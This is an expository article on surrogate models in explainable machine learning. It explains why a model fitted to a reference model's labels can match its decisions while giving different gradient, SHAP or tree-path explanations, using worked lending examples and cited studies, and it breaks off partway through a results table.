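# Surrogate models that copy only the decision boundary: lost fidelity and misleading explanations

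## What a surrogate model is and what it copies

In machine learning, a surrogate model is a simple model built to imitate a complicated one and interpreted in its place. The complicated one, called the reference model, is the trained model that makes the actual decisions somebody wants explained. It might be a neural network or a random forest. A random forest is a tree ensemble, a model that combines many decision trees by voting or summing their outputs. A person can easily follow one small decision tree, but not a few hundred voting together. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) express the hope that people can interpret the simple model instead if it is similar enough to the complicated one. Whether this works depends largely on what counts as similar.

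People want surrogate models where decisions must be explained. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, give the example of a bank that is legally required to be able to explain why it refused a customer credit. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, treats explainability in *Managing explanations* (2025) as essential to accountability, regulatory compliance and consumer trust. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists surrogates in its *Annexe 3* among the supplementary ways to explain an opaque system.

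One alternative is to make decisions with a simple model from the start. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for this wherever possible, partly because an approximate surrogate adds more opacity and another source of error. They also observe that single decision trees rarely compete with ensembles on complex prediction tasks. With a surrogate, an organisation can keep using the ensemble for its decisions and give people a tree to read.

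### Two classes in a plane

Suppose a lender's reference model uses two facts about each applicant, called features: annual income and existing debt, both in thousands. If we plot income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis, each applicant is a point in a plane. The model computes a score, here between 0 and 1, and labels the applicant "approve" if the score is at or above a threshold of 0.5 and "reject" if it is below. If the score equals 0.5 exactly where debt equals income minus 10, those points form a slanting line, with approvals below it and rejections above. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. A real reference model may have dozens of features and an irregular boundary that nobody can draw, but the definition is the same.

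The score contains more information than the label. An applicant with income 40 and debt 28 is just on the approval side of the boundary and might score 0.6. One with income 60 and debt 5 is far from the boundary and might score 0.99, but both are labeled "approve". Someone who records only the labels can work out roughly where the boundary is, but not how steeply the score changes on either side of it.

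A small decision tree can be trained to imitate this model. Such a tree usually tests one feature at a time, so its cuts run parallel to the axes and divide the plane into rectangles. It can only approximate a slanting line with a staircase. One of its rules might read "if income is above 35 and debt is at most 30, approve". An applicant with income 38 and debt 29 satisfies that rule, but the reference model rejects this applicant because its debt limit at that income is 28. A tree with more steps follows the line more closely but takes longer to read.

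A decision tree fitted only to the reference model's labels is a boundary-matching surrogate. It can copy only the model's decision boundary, because the labels contain no other information about the model.

The lender's tree is also a global surrogate because it covers the whole plane. A local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of one applicant, where even a crooked boundary may look nearly straight. LIME and LORE are well-known tools for building local surrogates. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth away regions where the reference model behaves in distinct ways. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi et al., 2025) lists unstable explanations and high sensitivity to settings among the known faults of local methods.

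### The standard recipe

How anyone builds a surrogate depends on what they can see. Black-box access means being able to query a model, to send it inputs and get answers back, without seeing its parameters or internal states. White-box access means seeing those as well. The standard recipe needs only black-box access:

1. Collect a set of inputs, usually the reference model's training data or a sample that resembles it.
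2. Query the reference model on each input and record the label.
3. Fit a decision tree, a rule list or a linear model to those inputs, with the recorded labels as the right answers.

The fitting does not use the true outcomes. If the lender's model wrongly rejected someone who would have repaid, a good surrogate rejects that person too. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, gives a five-line Python example. The code trains a small neural network, stores its predicted labels and fits a decision tree of depth three to them. Such a tree applies at most three tests to any input and has at most eight endpoints, so a person can read it.

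Burkart and Huber write the recipe as an optimisation problem:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \in \mathcal{I}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} S(w(x), b(x))$$

Here *b* is the reference model, $\mathcal{I}$ is a family of models simple enough to read, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs and *S* is a penalty for disagreement. The surrogate *w\** is the model in $\mathcal{I}$ with the lowest average penalty. When *S* is 0 for matching labels and 1 for different ones, the sum counts disagreements. $\mathcal{X}$ spans the data for a global surrogate and only the area around a single input for a local one. The formula does not take into account how *b* computes its outputs.

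Researchers choose the type of readable model mostly by convention. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) found that researchers recognise a small set of models as easy to understand: decision trees, rules and linear models. They add that researchers usually estimate readability from size alone, such as the depth of a tree, and that none of the work they reviewed measured how long a person takes to understand an explanation.

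People use surrogates to get different kinds of explanation, and Piaggesi and colleagues name three as the commonly studied ones. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its part in a decision, such as +0.3 for income and −0.4 for debt. A counterfactual is a changed input, usually the nearest, that would receive a different label. For the applicant with income 38 and debt 29, it could be the same applicant with a debt of 28. A rule states conditions that lead to a label, like the earlier "income above 35" rule, and so does the path through a decision tree from its first question to its answer.

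Unlike a surrogate model, a circuit is a subset of a neural network's own components and connections that suffices for one behaviour. Finding one requires white-box access. The usual test, described in *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), is to replace the activity of everything outside the circuit and check whether the network still performs the behaviour.

### Extraction from answers and extraction from internals

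Surrogate modelling is older than most of the models people now apply it to. In the 1990s, researchers extracted readable rules from neural networks and classified their methods by how much they used the network's internals. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and relate its outputs to its inputs, decompositional methods work from individual neurons and weights, and "eclectic" methods fall in between. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) dates this taxonomy to 1995, and *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* (González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, 2017) still uses it to summarise the field.

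The classic pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996) describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It relies on the fact that a trained network can label any number of inputs. TREPAN first has the network relabel its own training examples. It then grows a decision tree, always expanding the node with the most potential to increase agreement between the tree and the network. To measure that potential, it multiplies the estimated share of inputs that reach the node by the share of those on which the tree and network still disagree.

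An ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs short of data lower in the tree, because every split divides the examples again. At each node, TREPAN makes more examples by generating random inputs that meet all the conditions on the path so far and getting their labels from the network. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing any split. A split can be a compound condition such as "at least two of these three hold". A branch ends once the network gives nearly all the inputs there the same label, and Craven and Shavlik capped the tree at 15 internal nodes.

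On four datasets, the trees gave the same label as their networks for between 85.7% and 95.9% of test examples. They were also more accurate than trees grown directly from the data. On heart-disease records, the network was 84.5% accurate, the TREPAN tree 81.8%, and a tree from the standard C4.5 algorithm 71.0%. These results are impressive for such small trees, but on a set of DNA sequences, where agreement was lowest, the tree contradicted the network on about one test example in seven. Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy, size and label agreement, but did not test whether the trees relied on the same features as the networks.

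TREPAN can also generate unrealistic inputs, because it models each feature's distribution separately and may combine values that no real case would have. González and colleagues note that a network's output on such inputs may be meaningless. They cite a comparison of TREPAN variants in which the version that generated no new examples performed best.

Decompositional methods use the network's hidden units, the neurons between input and output. One of them, CRED, first builds decision trees that predict the network's output from the activity of its hidden units. It then builds trees that predict that activity from the inputs, and substitutes the second set of rules into the first to get rules that predict the output from the inputs. DeepRED extends this procedure to deep networks, working layer by layer.

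Whether looking inside a network works better than using only its answers depends on the network. It helps most when short rules can express the network's internal structure. One test used the parity function, which depends on whether the number of ones among eight inputs is odd or even. DeepRED recovered the function and its intermediate stages from a sparse network that researchers had wired by hand to compute parity in stages, and it needed far fewer examples than a pedagogical method. González and colleagues could not repeat this with fully connected networks of the same layout after ordinary training. When they extracted rules from only part of the possible inputs, accuracy on the remaining inputs never rose above 50%, which is chance level for parity.

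### White-box condensing

White-box condensing means making a smaller or simpler model from the reference model's own internal parts, instead of fitting a new model to its outputs. The term is not established, and the practice goes by other names. The oldest is decompositional extraction. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that compiles a tree ensemble into a single decision tree that gives the same output for every possible input. They also cover equivalence-preserving simplification, which removes neurons or trees from a trained model without changing any of its predictions. For language models, Senthil Kumar uses the name circuit condensation for training a small add-on to a model so that one behaviour runs through fewer connections. This stretches the definition slightly, because the add-on changes the computation as well as trimming it.

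A condensed model can still serve as a surrogate, because people read it in place of the original. It differs from other surrogates in what it is built from. In a comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues, SIRUS and Node Harvest each grew a new forest on the reference forest's predictions and took their rules from the new one. Their explanations therefore used none of the original forest's structure, although both methods can sound like white-box methods because they reduce a forest to a set of rules. The inTrees method does take its rules from the reference forest's own branches, but it selects them by how well they predict the true outcomes, so the resulting rule list may still decide some cases differently from the forest.

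### Same decisions, same reasons

Anyone relying on a surrogate, however it was made, needs to know whether it makes the same decisions as the reference model and whether it makes them for the same reasons. Label fidelity measures agreement in decisions as the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, to which both models give the same label. Explanation fidelity measures agreement in reasons by how closely an explanation drawn from the surrogate matches the same kind of explanation drawn from the reference model.

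High label fidelity does not guarantee explanation fidelity. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes this point in its online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, and recommends comparing the surrogate's explanations with the original model's for the same inputs. Mairhöfer and colleagues give the same warning about surrogates fitted to a forest's predictions, and their tests of twelve methods support it. inTrees performed best overall on real classification datasets, but in the classification simulations a different method, which selects the forest's most representative tree, most closely matched the forest's own use of variables.

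In the lender's plane, a surrogate can match every label on file without copying the reference model's boundary. Suppose the applicants on file form two groups. The reference model approves everyone in the first, who have incomes of 50 to 70 and debts of 5 to 20, and rejects everyone in the second, who have incomes of 15 to 25 and debts of 25 to 40. A tree that splits only on whether income exceeds 35 reproduces every label, and so does one that splits only on whether debt is below 22. The reference model weighs income against debt instead of using either cut-off. A rejected applicant with income 20 and debt 38 who consults the income tree will conclude that an income of 36 would have been enough, but the reference model rejects anyone with that debt until their income reaches 48.

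## Deciding what the surrogate must match: labels, scores or reasons

The lender's income tree matched every label on file, but it misled an applicant because its boundary was in the wrong place. If it had copied the reference model's boundary exactly, the two models would have made the same decision for every applicant. This may seem to contradict the complaint that boundary-matching surrogates get some decisions wrong.

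Take any input that is not on the boundary. It lies in some region, a connected patch of the input space in which the label stays the same. Two models with the same boundary have the same regions. If they also give each region the same label, they give this input the same label, and nothing in the argument depends on which input it was. The region labels have to match too, because a perverse lender who approved exactly the people the first lender rejects would have the same boundary. (The two models also need the same rule for inputs exactly on the boundary.)

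Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021) prove in *How to Explain Neural Networks* that a surrogate gives every input the same label as the original classifier if and only if it has the same decision boundary. They also define a numerical match, in which the surrogate's score stays within some error of the original score at every input. Neither kind of match implies the other. Suppose a surrogate's score is always within 0.05 of the lender's. Anyone whom the lender scores above 0.55 or below 0.45 must get the same label from both, but an applicant whom the lender scores at 0.52 may get 0.48 from the surrogate and be rejected. Dong and colleagues prove that the labels match once the error is small enough, but the allowed error depends on the input and shrinks to zero towards the boundary. Conversely, a surrogate can get every label right while its scores are far from the original's.

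A surrogate that labels some inputs differently from the original model has copied the boundary inexactly, like the small tree with its staircase. People may miss the difference if they sample only inputs on which the two models agree.

A surrogate that matches the model's labels can also lead to different decisions when those decisions depend on more than the label. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features, where the number itself matters. A lender that approves more people than it has money for may rank them by score. Another may send cases with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 to a loan officer, which adds a boundary at each of those scores. Labels of "approve" and "reject" don't show where those boundaries are or what would happen if the lender raised its threshold.

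### Two scores with one boundary

Explanations can differ even if no label does. To see how, subtract the threshold from the reference model's score and call the result *f*, so that *f* is positive for approvals, negative for rejections and zero on the boundary. Multiplying *f* by any positive function *u* gives a new score *g* with the same sign everywhere, and therefore the same labels:

$$g(x) = u(x)\, f(x), \qquad u(x) > 0$$

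If two smooth scores *f* and *g* give the same labels, and neither has a zero gradient anywhere on the boundary, then *g* must equal *f* multiplied by a smooth positive function *u*. (The gradient lists how fast a score changes as each feature increases.) *Convex defining functions for convex domains* (Herbig and McNeal, 2009) states this result geometrically, for functions that define the same region. Away from the boundary, *u* is *g* divided by *f*, which is positive because the signs agree. On the boundary that ratio is zero over zero, but the non-zero gradients mean that both scores cross zero at a definite rate. The function *u* therefore extends smoothly to the boundary, where it equals the ratio of the two rates.

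The product rule then gives the gradient of *g*:

$$\nabla g = u\,\nabla f + f\,\nabla u$$

On the boundary *f* is zero, so the second term disappears. The two gradients are then parallel and give the features the same relative importance. Away from the boundary, almost nothing restricts the second term. If *u* is the exponential $e^{a \cdot x}$ for some fixed list of numbers *a*, the gradient of *g* is $e^{a \cdot x}(\nabla f + f a)$. At any single input off the boundary, we can choose *a* to make this gradient point in any direction. So for any applicant off the boundary and any ranking of the features, there is a model that labels every possible applicant as the reference model does and whose gradient gives that ranking for that applicant.

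Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, describe input gradients as perpendicular to the decision boundary. This is exactly true on the boundary, but elsewhere the gradient is perpendicular to the contour of equal score through the input, and two models with the same boundary can have quite different contours. Knowing the type of model narrows the possibilities. For example, an exact boundary can in principle determine much of a ReLU network, a common type of neural network made of piecewise linear units, because the boundary bends where those units switch on or off.

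A small example has two features and these scores:

$$f = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad g = f\, e^{5x_1}$$

Let *g* be the reference model and *f* the surrogate. A linear *f* fitted to *g*'s labels could find the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ exactly and have 100% label fidelity. Its gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so it gives both features equal credit. The gradient of *g* is proportional to (1 + 5*f*, 1), which depends on the input.

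At the approved input (0.9, 0.6), *f* is 0.5 and the gradient of *g* is proportional to (3.5, 1). The first feature's share is about 78% and the second's 22%, against 50% each in the surrogate. At the rejected input (0.2, 0.3), *f* is −0.5 and the gradient of *g* is proportional to (−1.5, 1). Raising $x_1$ slightly therefore lowers the reference model's score, and an applicant who learned this might conclude that a high $x_1$ counts against them. But as $x_1$ increases, the score falls from about −1.4 to −2.4 at $x_1$ = 0.5, then rises to zero at the boundary, where $x_1$ = 0.7. The negative gradient correctly describes *g* near the rejected input but could mislead an applicant who is trying to get approved.

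The two scores also rank applicants differently. The applicant at (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.1 under *f* and about 9.0 under *g*, while the applicant at (0.2, 0.95) scores 0.15 under *f* and about 0.41 under *g*. Both applicants are approved under both models, but if there is money for only one loan, it goes to the second applicant under *f* and the first under *g*.

The same problem affects methods that don't use gradients. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. With two features, we can compute these values by starting from a baseline input, switching the features to the applicant's values one at a time in both possible orders, and averaging the change in score that each switch produces. For (0.9, 0.6) with a baseline of (0, 0), the first feature gets 60% of the change under *f* and about 41%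 under *g*, so a different feature matters more in each model. If we replace the score with the label, coded as 1 or 0, each feature gets exactly half under both models, because the label changes only once both features have switched.

One remedy is to train the surrogate to match the ranking of inputs as well as the labels. Two models that rank all inputs in the same order have the same contours, so their gradients are parallel wherever neither is zero. This is guaranteed only if the rankings match exactly. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000$x_1$) to a score changes it by at most 0.01 but can change its gradient for $x_1$ by as much as 10. A decision tree's score is constant inside each rectangle, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, however closely its score follows the reference model's.

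### Which explanations survive an exact match

The table sorts common explanations by the information needed to compute them. "Yes" means that two models that match exactly in the stated way must yield the same explanation, provided the method, its settings and any background data are also the same.

| Explanation | Computed from | Same if the boundary and region labels match? | Same if the scores match? |
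|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | Boundary and a measure of distance | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficient reason: feature values that fix the label whatever the others are | Labels | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values of the label | Labels and background data | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient of a smooth score, on the boundary | Score | Direction only | Yes |
| Gradient elsewhere | Score | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients: gradients added up along a line from a baseline to the input | Score | No | Yes |
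| Marginal Shapley values of the score | Score and background data | No | Yes |
| DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass the score back through a network layer by layer | Score and the network's layers | No | No |
| Path through a decision tree | Tree structure | No | No |
| Circuit | Internal components and connections | No | No |

Copying the decision boundary is enough to preserve nearest counterfactuals, because they depend only on where the boundary is. Herbig and McNeal define the distance from an input to the boundary using only the points on the boundary, and show that near a smooth boundary each input has a single nearest point. Further away there may be ties, but both models have the same ones. In the example with *f* and *g*, the smallest change that gets (0.2, 0.3) approved under either model is to raise each feature by 0.25, even though the reference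 model's gradient for $x_1$ is negative there. In practice, many counterfactual tools look for something other than the nearest point, for instance by adding penalties. The two models are then guaranteed to give the same results only for what the tools compute from labels.

A surrogate that matches the boundary also preserves sufficient reasons. The lender's boundary puts the highest acceptable debt at income minus 10, so an applicant with an income of 8 would be rejected even with no debt. Their income alone is therefore a sufficient reason for the rejection under every model with that boundary. An applicant may have several sufficient reasons, so a proper comparison of two models should cover all of them or use the same rule to choose one.

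The rows further down depend on whether an explanation describes a function or how that function is computed. Sundararajan and colleagues propose an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires an attribution method to give identical attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. They argue that training can arrive by chance at either of two parameter settings for the same function, and that attributions should not depend on which one it reaches. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy the axiom, and DeepLIFT and LRP among those that do not.

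*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a way to rewire an image network without changing its output for any image, yet LRP with one particular propagation rule then moves nearly all the attribution to image regions that are disconnected from the output being explained. The rewiring adds neurons whose contributions cancel out in the next layer, but the rule counts only the positive ones.

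Trees have the same difficulty. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) compares two trees that compute the same function on a square, with one value on the bottom half, another on the top left and a third on the top right. One tree tests the vertical feature first, so inputs in the bottom half need only that test. The other tree starts with the horizontal feature, although that test makes no difference to the result for inputs in the bottom half. Someone who took this tree's path as the explanation for those inputs would think the horizontal feature played a part.

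TreeSHAP, the popular version of SHAP for tree models, also gives the two trees different attributions when it runs in "path-dependent" mode. This mode uses the share of training records that went down each branch, so its results depend on the order of the tests. With the numbers that Filom and colleagues chose, an input in the top left gets −0.49 for the horizontal feature and −0.25 for the vertical one from the first tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 from the second. The two features swap rank for 27% of the data. Marginal Shapley values, which depend only on the function, are the same for both trees.

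Whether an explanation method should ignore the model's internal computation depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone asking which features influence the output has good reason to prefer a method that ignores it. Someone looking for a circuit wants to understand the computation itself, so even a surrogate that matched the model's score at every input would not help. *Reasons* can therefore mean three things, each more demanding than the last: facts that follow from the labels, facts that follow from the scores, or facts about the computation. People who commission a surrogate often don't say which they want. The lender's rejected applicants mostly need the first kind, because they want to know what would change the answer. A compliance officer who wants features ranked by influence on the score needs the second.

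### Agreement on the records only

Everything so far assumed that the two models match exactly at every possible input. Usually people know only that the models agree on some set of records, which is a much weaker condition.

Suppose the lender's file has two income fields, one from the application form and one from the tax authority, and the two are equal for everybody on file. One model approves anyone whose stated income is at least 35, and another applies the same threshold to taxed income. The models agree on every record, yet an attribution assigns all the importance to stated income in the first model and to taxed income in the second. If stated income is plotted against taxed income, one decision boundary is vertical and the other horizontal, but both cross the diagonal, where all the records lie, at the same point. The models would disagree about an applicant with a stated income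 of 40 and a taxed income of 30, but no such person is on file, and collecting more records with equal incomes would not reveal the difference.

Ross and colleagues built a dataset with this property from tiny colour images in two classes. In the first class, the four corner pixels all have the same colour, and the three pixels in the top middle all have different colours. In the second class, neither is true. A network can sort the images perfectly using only the corners or only the top middle. Their network learned the corner rule every time they trained it from a new random start. When they penalised it for having large gradients at the corner pixels, it learned the top-middle rule instead. At intermediate settings, it used a mixture of the two. When they penalised both rules, it did no better than guessing.

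The labels favoured neither rule, so the unpenalised network's consistent use of the corners came from the way it learns. That network's own labels would not show which pixels it used. A decision tree fitted to them might use the top middle instead, because trees learn differently, and its label fidelity on such images would still be perfect.

### How often trained models agree on labels and differ on features

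*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) is the largest study cited here of how often ordinary models agree on a label but differ in their explanations. A hypothesis class is a family of models of the same form, such as tree-based or linear models.

The study used 24 tabular datasets from areas such as health, credit and criminal justice, with between 4 and 856 features each. For each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained five models on the true outcomes. Four were tree ensembles (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and the fifth was a logistic regression, which is linear. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave 360 models. Thackshanaramana then computed SHAP attributions for each model on the test records where all five models gave the same label. Each pair of models was compared using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two models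 rank the features identically and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5, which the study counts as substantially different explanations. In 18.0%, it was below 0.3. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. The models also disagreed about the top features, where people look first. In 76.8% of pairs, the two models did not share all three of their top features.

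On census records, XGBoost and logistic regression gave 200 people the same income label but had different top-three features for 99.5% of them. The top three were typically marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. Someone checking for sex discrimination would find a warning sign only in the logistic regression explanation. On records from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, the main factor for people whom both models labelled high-risk was prior convictions in XGBoost but age in logistic regression.

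In these findings, "identical predictions" means the same label on the records compared. All five models agreed on an average of 68.3% of the test records, so they did not all share a decision boundary. The study is strong evidence that the same label on a given record does not imply the same attribution, but it did not test models whose boundaries match exactly. None of the models was a surrogate for another. A surrogate fitted to a reference model's labels might match that model more closely on both labels and attributions, so 35.4% cannot be taken as the failure rate of surrogates.

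Some of the gap between trees and linear models may also come from the explanation software. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. In a smaller check on five datasets, it used LIME for both, and the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME approximating every model with a linear one, which hides part of the difference. That is plausible, but the switch from two algorithms to one could also account for some of the drop.

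The paper claims that the hypothesis class drives the disagreement. Thackshanaramana tested this by training models on identical data splits. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, with no variation, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. The perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling and the two runs probably produced the same model. In a further comparison that included neural networks, the correlation was below 0.5 for 34.4% of pairs of neural networks, not far from the 40.1% for pairs of a linear and a tree-based model. Thackshanaramana acknowledges this as a limitation. The hypothesis class clearly matters, but it is one of several causes of the disagreement.

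The study also offers a theorem about why trees and linear models differ. It assumes that the true relationship in the data contains at least one feature interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, as when experience raises pay more for people with more education. The proof adds the condition that the interacting features are not perfectly correlated. In a linear model, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

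$$\varphi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight and $\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ its average. No other feature appears in the formula. A tree that has learned the interaction has attributions with an extra term that depends on both features, and for some inputs this changes the ranking. The theorem concludes that tree models agree with each other more than with linear models, by a margin that does not vanish as the data grow.

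The mechanism is convincing, but the proof switches between two kinds of Shapley values. To show that the explanations of two tree models converge, the appendix argues that their labels converge and that their Shapley values must therefore converge too. This is true for Shapley values of labels, but it is true for any two models whose labels converge, including a tree and a linear model, so the gap between their explanations would disappear. To show that trees and linear models differ, the proof uses Shapley values of scores instead. Matching labels are not enough to make those converge, even for two trees, as the example of *f* and *g* showed. The result needs the stronger assumption that the trees learn the same score.

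Bordt, Finck and colleagues earlier gave smaller examples of the same thing in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They trained a linear regression and a random forest to predict whether a diabetes patient's disease would progress more than the median. The models were 71% and 74% accurate and agreed on 94% of test predictions. Even when both models gave a patient the same label, their SHAP attributions could be quite different. Bordt and colleagues show this for individual patients but do not estimate how common it is.

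They attribute the differences to the exact shape of the decision boundary. This must be true for counterfactuals, because models with the same boundary have the same counterfactuals. In their test on German credit records, a boosted tree and a logistic regression gave a typical person the same label, but fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the tree also worked for the regression. On breast-cancer data, many single-feature changes flipped the linear model's label, but none flipped the random forest's. The boundary's shape only partly explains the differences in SHAP, because attributions of the score could differ even if the boundaries were identical.

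Even models of the same type can predict the same class for an input and have different attributions. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, where they trained pools of 100 networks with the same architecture and data, changing one source of randomness at a time. On tabular data, the networks' top features generally overlapped least when the initial weights varied. They caution that different attributions are evidence that models respond to different features, but do not prove that their internal mechanisms differ.

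### Whether the explanations are equally good

One might reply that if two models are equally accurate and give the same answer, their explanations of it may be equally good, so it matters little which one people read.

Bordt and colleagues make the most serious argument for this view, although they use it to criticize explanations in general. They hold that a complex model has no single "true reason" for a decision. Every attribution method relies on choices, such as which baseline to compare with, and mathematics doesn't determine which choice is correct. If the reference model has no true reason, it is hard to see how a surrogate could get the reason wrong.

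Attributions do depend on these choices, but once somebody has fixed the method, its settings and the background data, the reference model has a definite attribution, and the surrogate's either agrees with it or does not. In the example above, the gradient of *g* for $x_1$ at (0.2, 0.3) is about −4.1, while the surrogate's is 1. Those values hold whether or not gradients are a good kind of explanation. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it reflects the model's actual predictive behaviour. By that definition, the surrogate's gradient is not faithful to *g*, although it is perfectly faithful to *f*.

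Some differences between models have consequences that don't depend on the attribution method. The two models that use different income fields are an example. If the tax authority corrects an applicant's taxed income from 30 to 40 and the stated income stays at 30, only the second model changes its answer. An applicant who had read an explanation drawn from the wrong model would have corrected the wrong field. The explanations looked equally good only because nobody had tested a case where the fields differ.

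Thackshanaramana rejects a milder version of the reply, that different models offer complementary views of the same pattern in the data, because the disagreement is uneven. When four models had similar attributions for a record, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the four disagreed. The argument is that complementary views would differ in a more regular way. This isn't persuasive, since two such views might well agree on easy cases and differ on hard ones. Thackshanaramana also acknowledges that the disagreement could be informative to someone choosing between a tree and a linear model.

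The reply does hold when people use models to learn about the world. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) discusses research that treats a feature's importance as a range over all the well-performing models, instead of a property of one. This approach makes sense for a biologist looking for genes linked to a disease, because the genes that one model happens to use may be interchangeable with others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models, which gives the biologist a reason to look at more of them.

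A rejected loan applicant is in a different position, because the lender used this particular model to reject them and will use it again if they reapply, even if training produced it partly by chance. Filom and colleagues draw a similar contrast between attributions that are "true to the model" and those that are "true to the data". An explanation from another accurate model may describe fairly well who tends to repay loans but still be wrong about what this lender's model would do with a corrected application.

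## Building a boundary-matching surrogate and finding where its decisions drift

Suppose a lender rescales income and credit history so that each runs from 0 to 1. Every applicant is then a point in a square with sides of length 1. The reference model approves an applicant if

$$0.6 \times \text{income} + 0.4 \times \text{history} > 0.5$$

and a surrogate built from its labels approves anyone with an income above 0.5. The surrogate's boundary is a vertical line through the middle of the square. The reference model's boundary slants, from an income of 0.83 where history is 0 to an income of 0.17 where history is 1. The two lines cross at the centre, and the models disagree in the two triangles between them. Each triangle has a base of 1/3 and a height of 1/2, so its area is 1/12, and together they cover one sixth of the square. If applicants were evenly spread, label fidelity would be about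 83%, although real applicants cluster and the figure depends on where.

An applicant with an income of 0.6 and a history of 0.1 is in the lower triangle. The reference model's total is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, so it rejects them, but the surrogate approves them because 0.6 is above 0.5. The reference model approves an applicant at (0.4, 0.9) because of their good history, but the surrogate rejects them.

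This surrogate is the best-fitting decision tree with only one split, with its split at an income of 0.5. The best single split on history would disagree with the reference model on a third of the square.

### Choosing the model and its targets

A larger tree does better because it can divide history into equal bands and give each band its own income cut-off, which turns the vertical line into a staircase. With *k* bands, the tree has 2*k* endpoints and disagrees with the reference model on 1/(6*k*) of the square. Four bands make a tree of depth three that disagrees on 4.2%, and a person can still read it. Getting below 1% takes 17 bands and 34 endpoints. A logistic regression can match this reference model everywhere because its boundary is a straight line. If the reference model approved everyone inside a rectangle, the tree would have the advantage.

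The builder also has to decide what to record from each query, unless the reference model returns only labels, as is often the case. If the model returns its score and the builder knows that the score is linear, three queries determine it exactly, provided the three points are not in a line. A label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on, so any finite number of labels leaves a range of possible lines.

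### Copying a classifier from its labels

In *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2021) study the most restrictive case, where the training data are lost and the reference model returns only labels. They call the task copying and say it aims to replicate a decision boundary exactly. A company might want a copy that people can read, or one that runs on software the original can't use.

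The builder follows the standard procedure, but draws synthetic inputs from a chosen distribution. The aim is to minimise the empirical fidelity error, *R*, the share of those inputs on which the copy and the reference model disagree.

Unlike ordinary machine learning, copying a model involves no noise in the labels, and the builder can generate as many labelled inputs as they like. Two applicants with identical records may behave differently in real life, but the reference model always gives the same input the same label. In theory, a flexible enough copy can therefore reach zero error on its synthetic inputs, and more inputs bring its error elsewhere towards zero too.

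Since the best achievable error is often known in advance, Unceta and colleagues propose looking for the simplest copy that comes close to it:

$$\min_\theta\ \Omega(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left| R(f_C) - R(f_C^\dagger) \right| < \varepsilon$$

The copy $f_C$ has parameters $\theta$ and complexity $\Omega(\theta)$. $f_C^\dagger$ is the copy with the lowest error, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error the builder will tolerate. In the loan example, a builder with a tolerance of 5 percentage points would choose the tree with four bands, because three bands leave 5.6% disagreement.

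The chosen family of models may be unable to reproduce the reference model's boundary exactly. Unceta and colleagues call the resulting mistakes capacity error. The synthetic sample is also finite, which matters most when one label occupies very little of the input space. If the lender approved only applicants with both income and history above 0.9, approvals would fill 1% of the square, so about ten of 1,000 uniform queries would be approved, even if half of the real applicants were. Unceta and colleagues reduce this problem, which they call volume imbalance, by sampling until every label is well represented.

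They tested copying on 60 public datasets, using a million synthetic inputs for each. In most cases the copies were about as accurate as their reference models. The table lists three of the exceptions, with the share of the original data on which each copy disagreed with its reference model.

| Dataset | Reference model and its accuracy | Decision tree copy | Logistic regression copy | Random forest copy |
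|---|---|---|---|---|
| energy-y1 (energy use of buildings) | Neural network, 96% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
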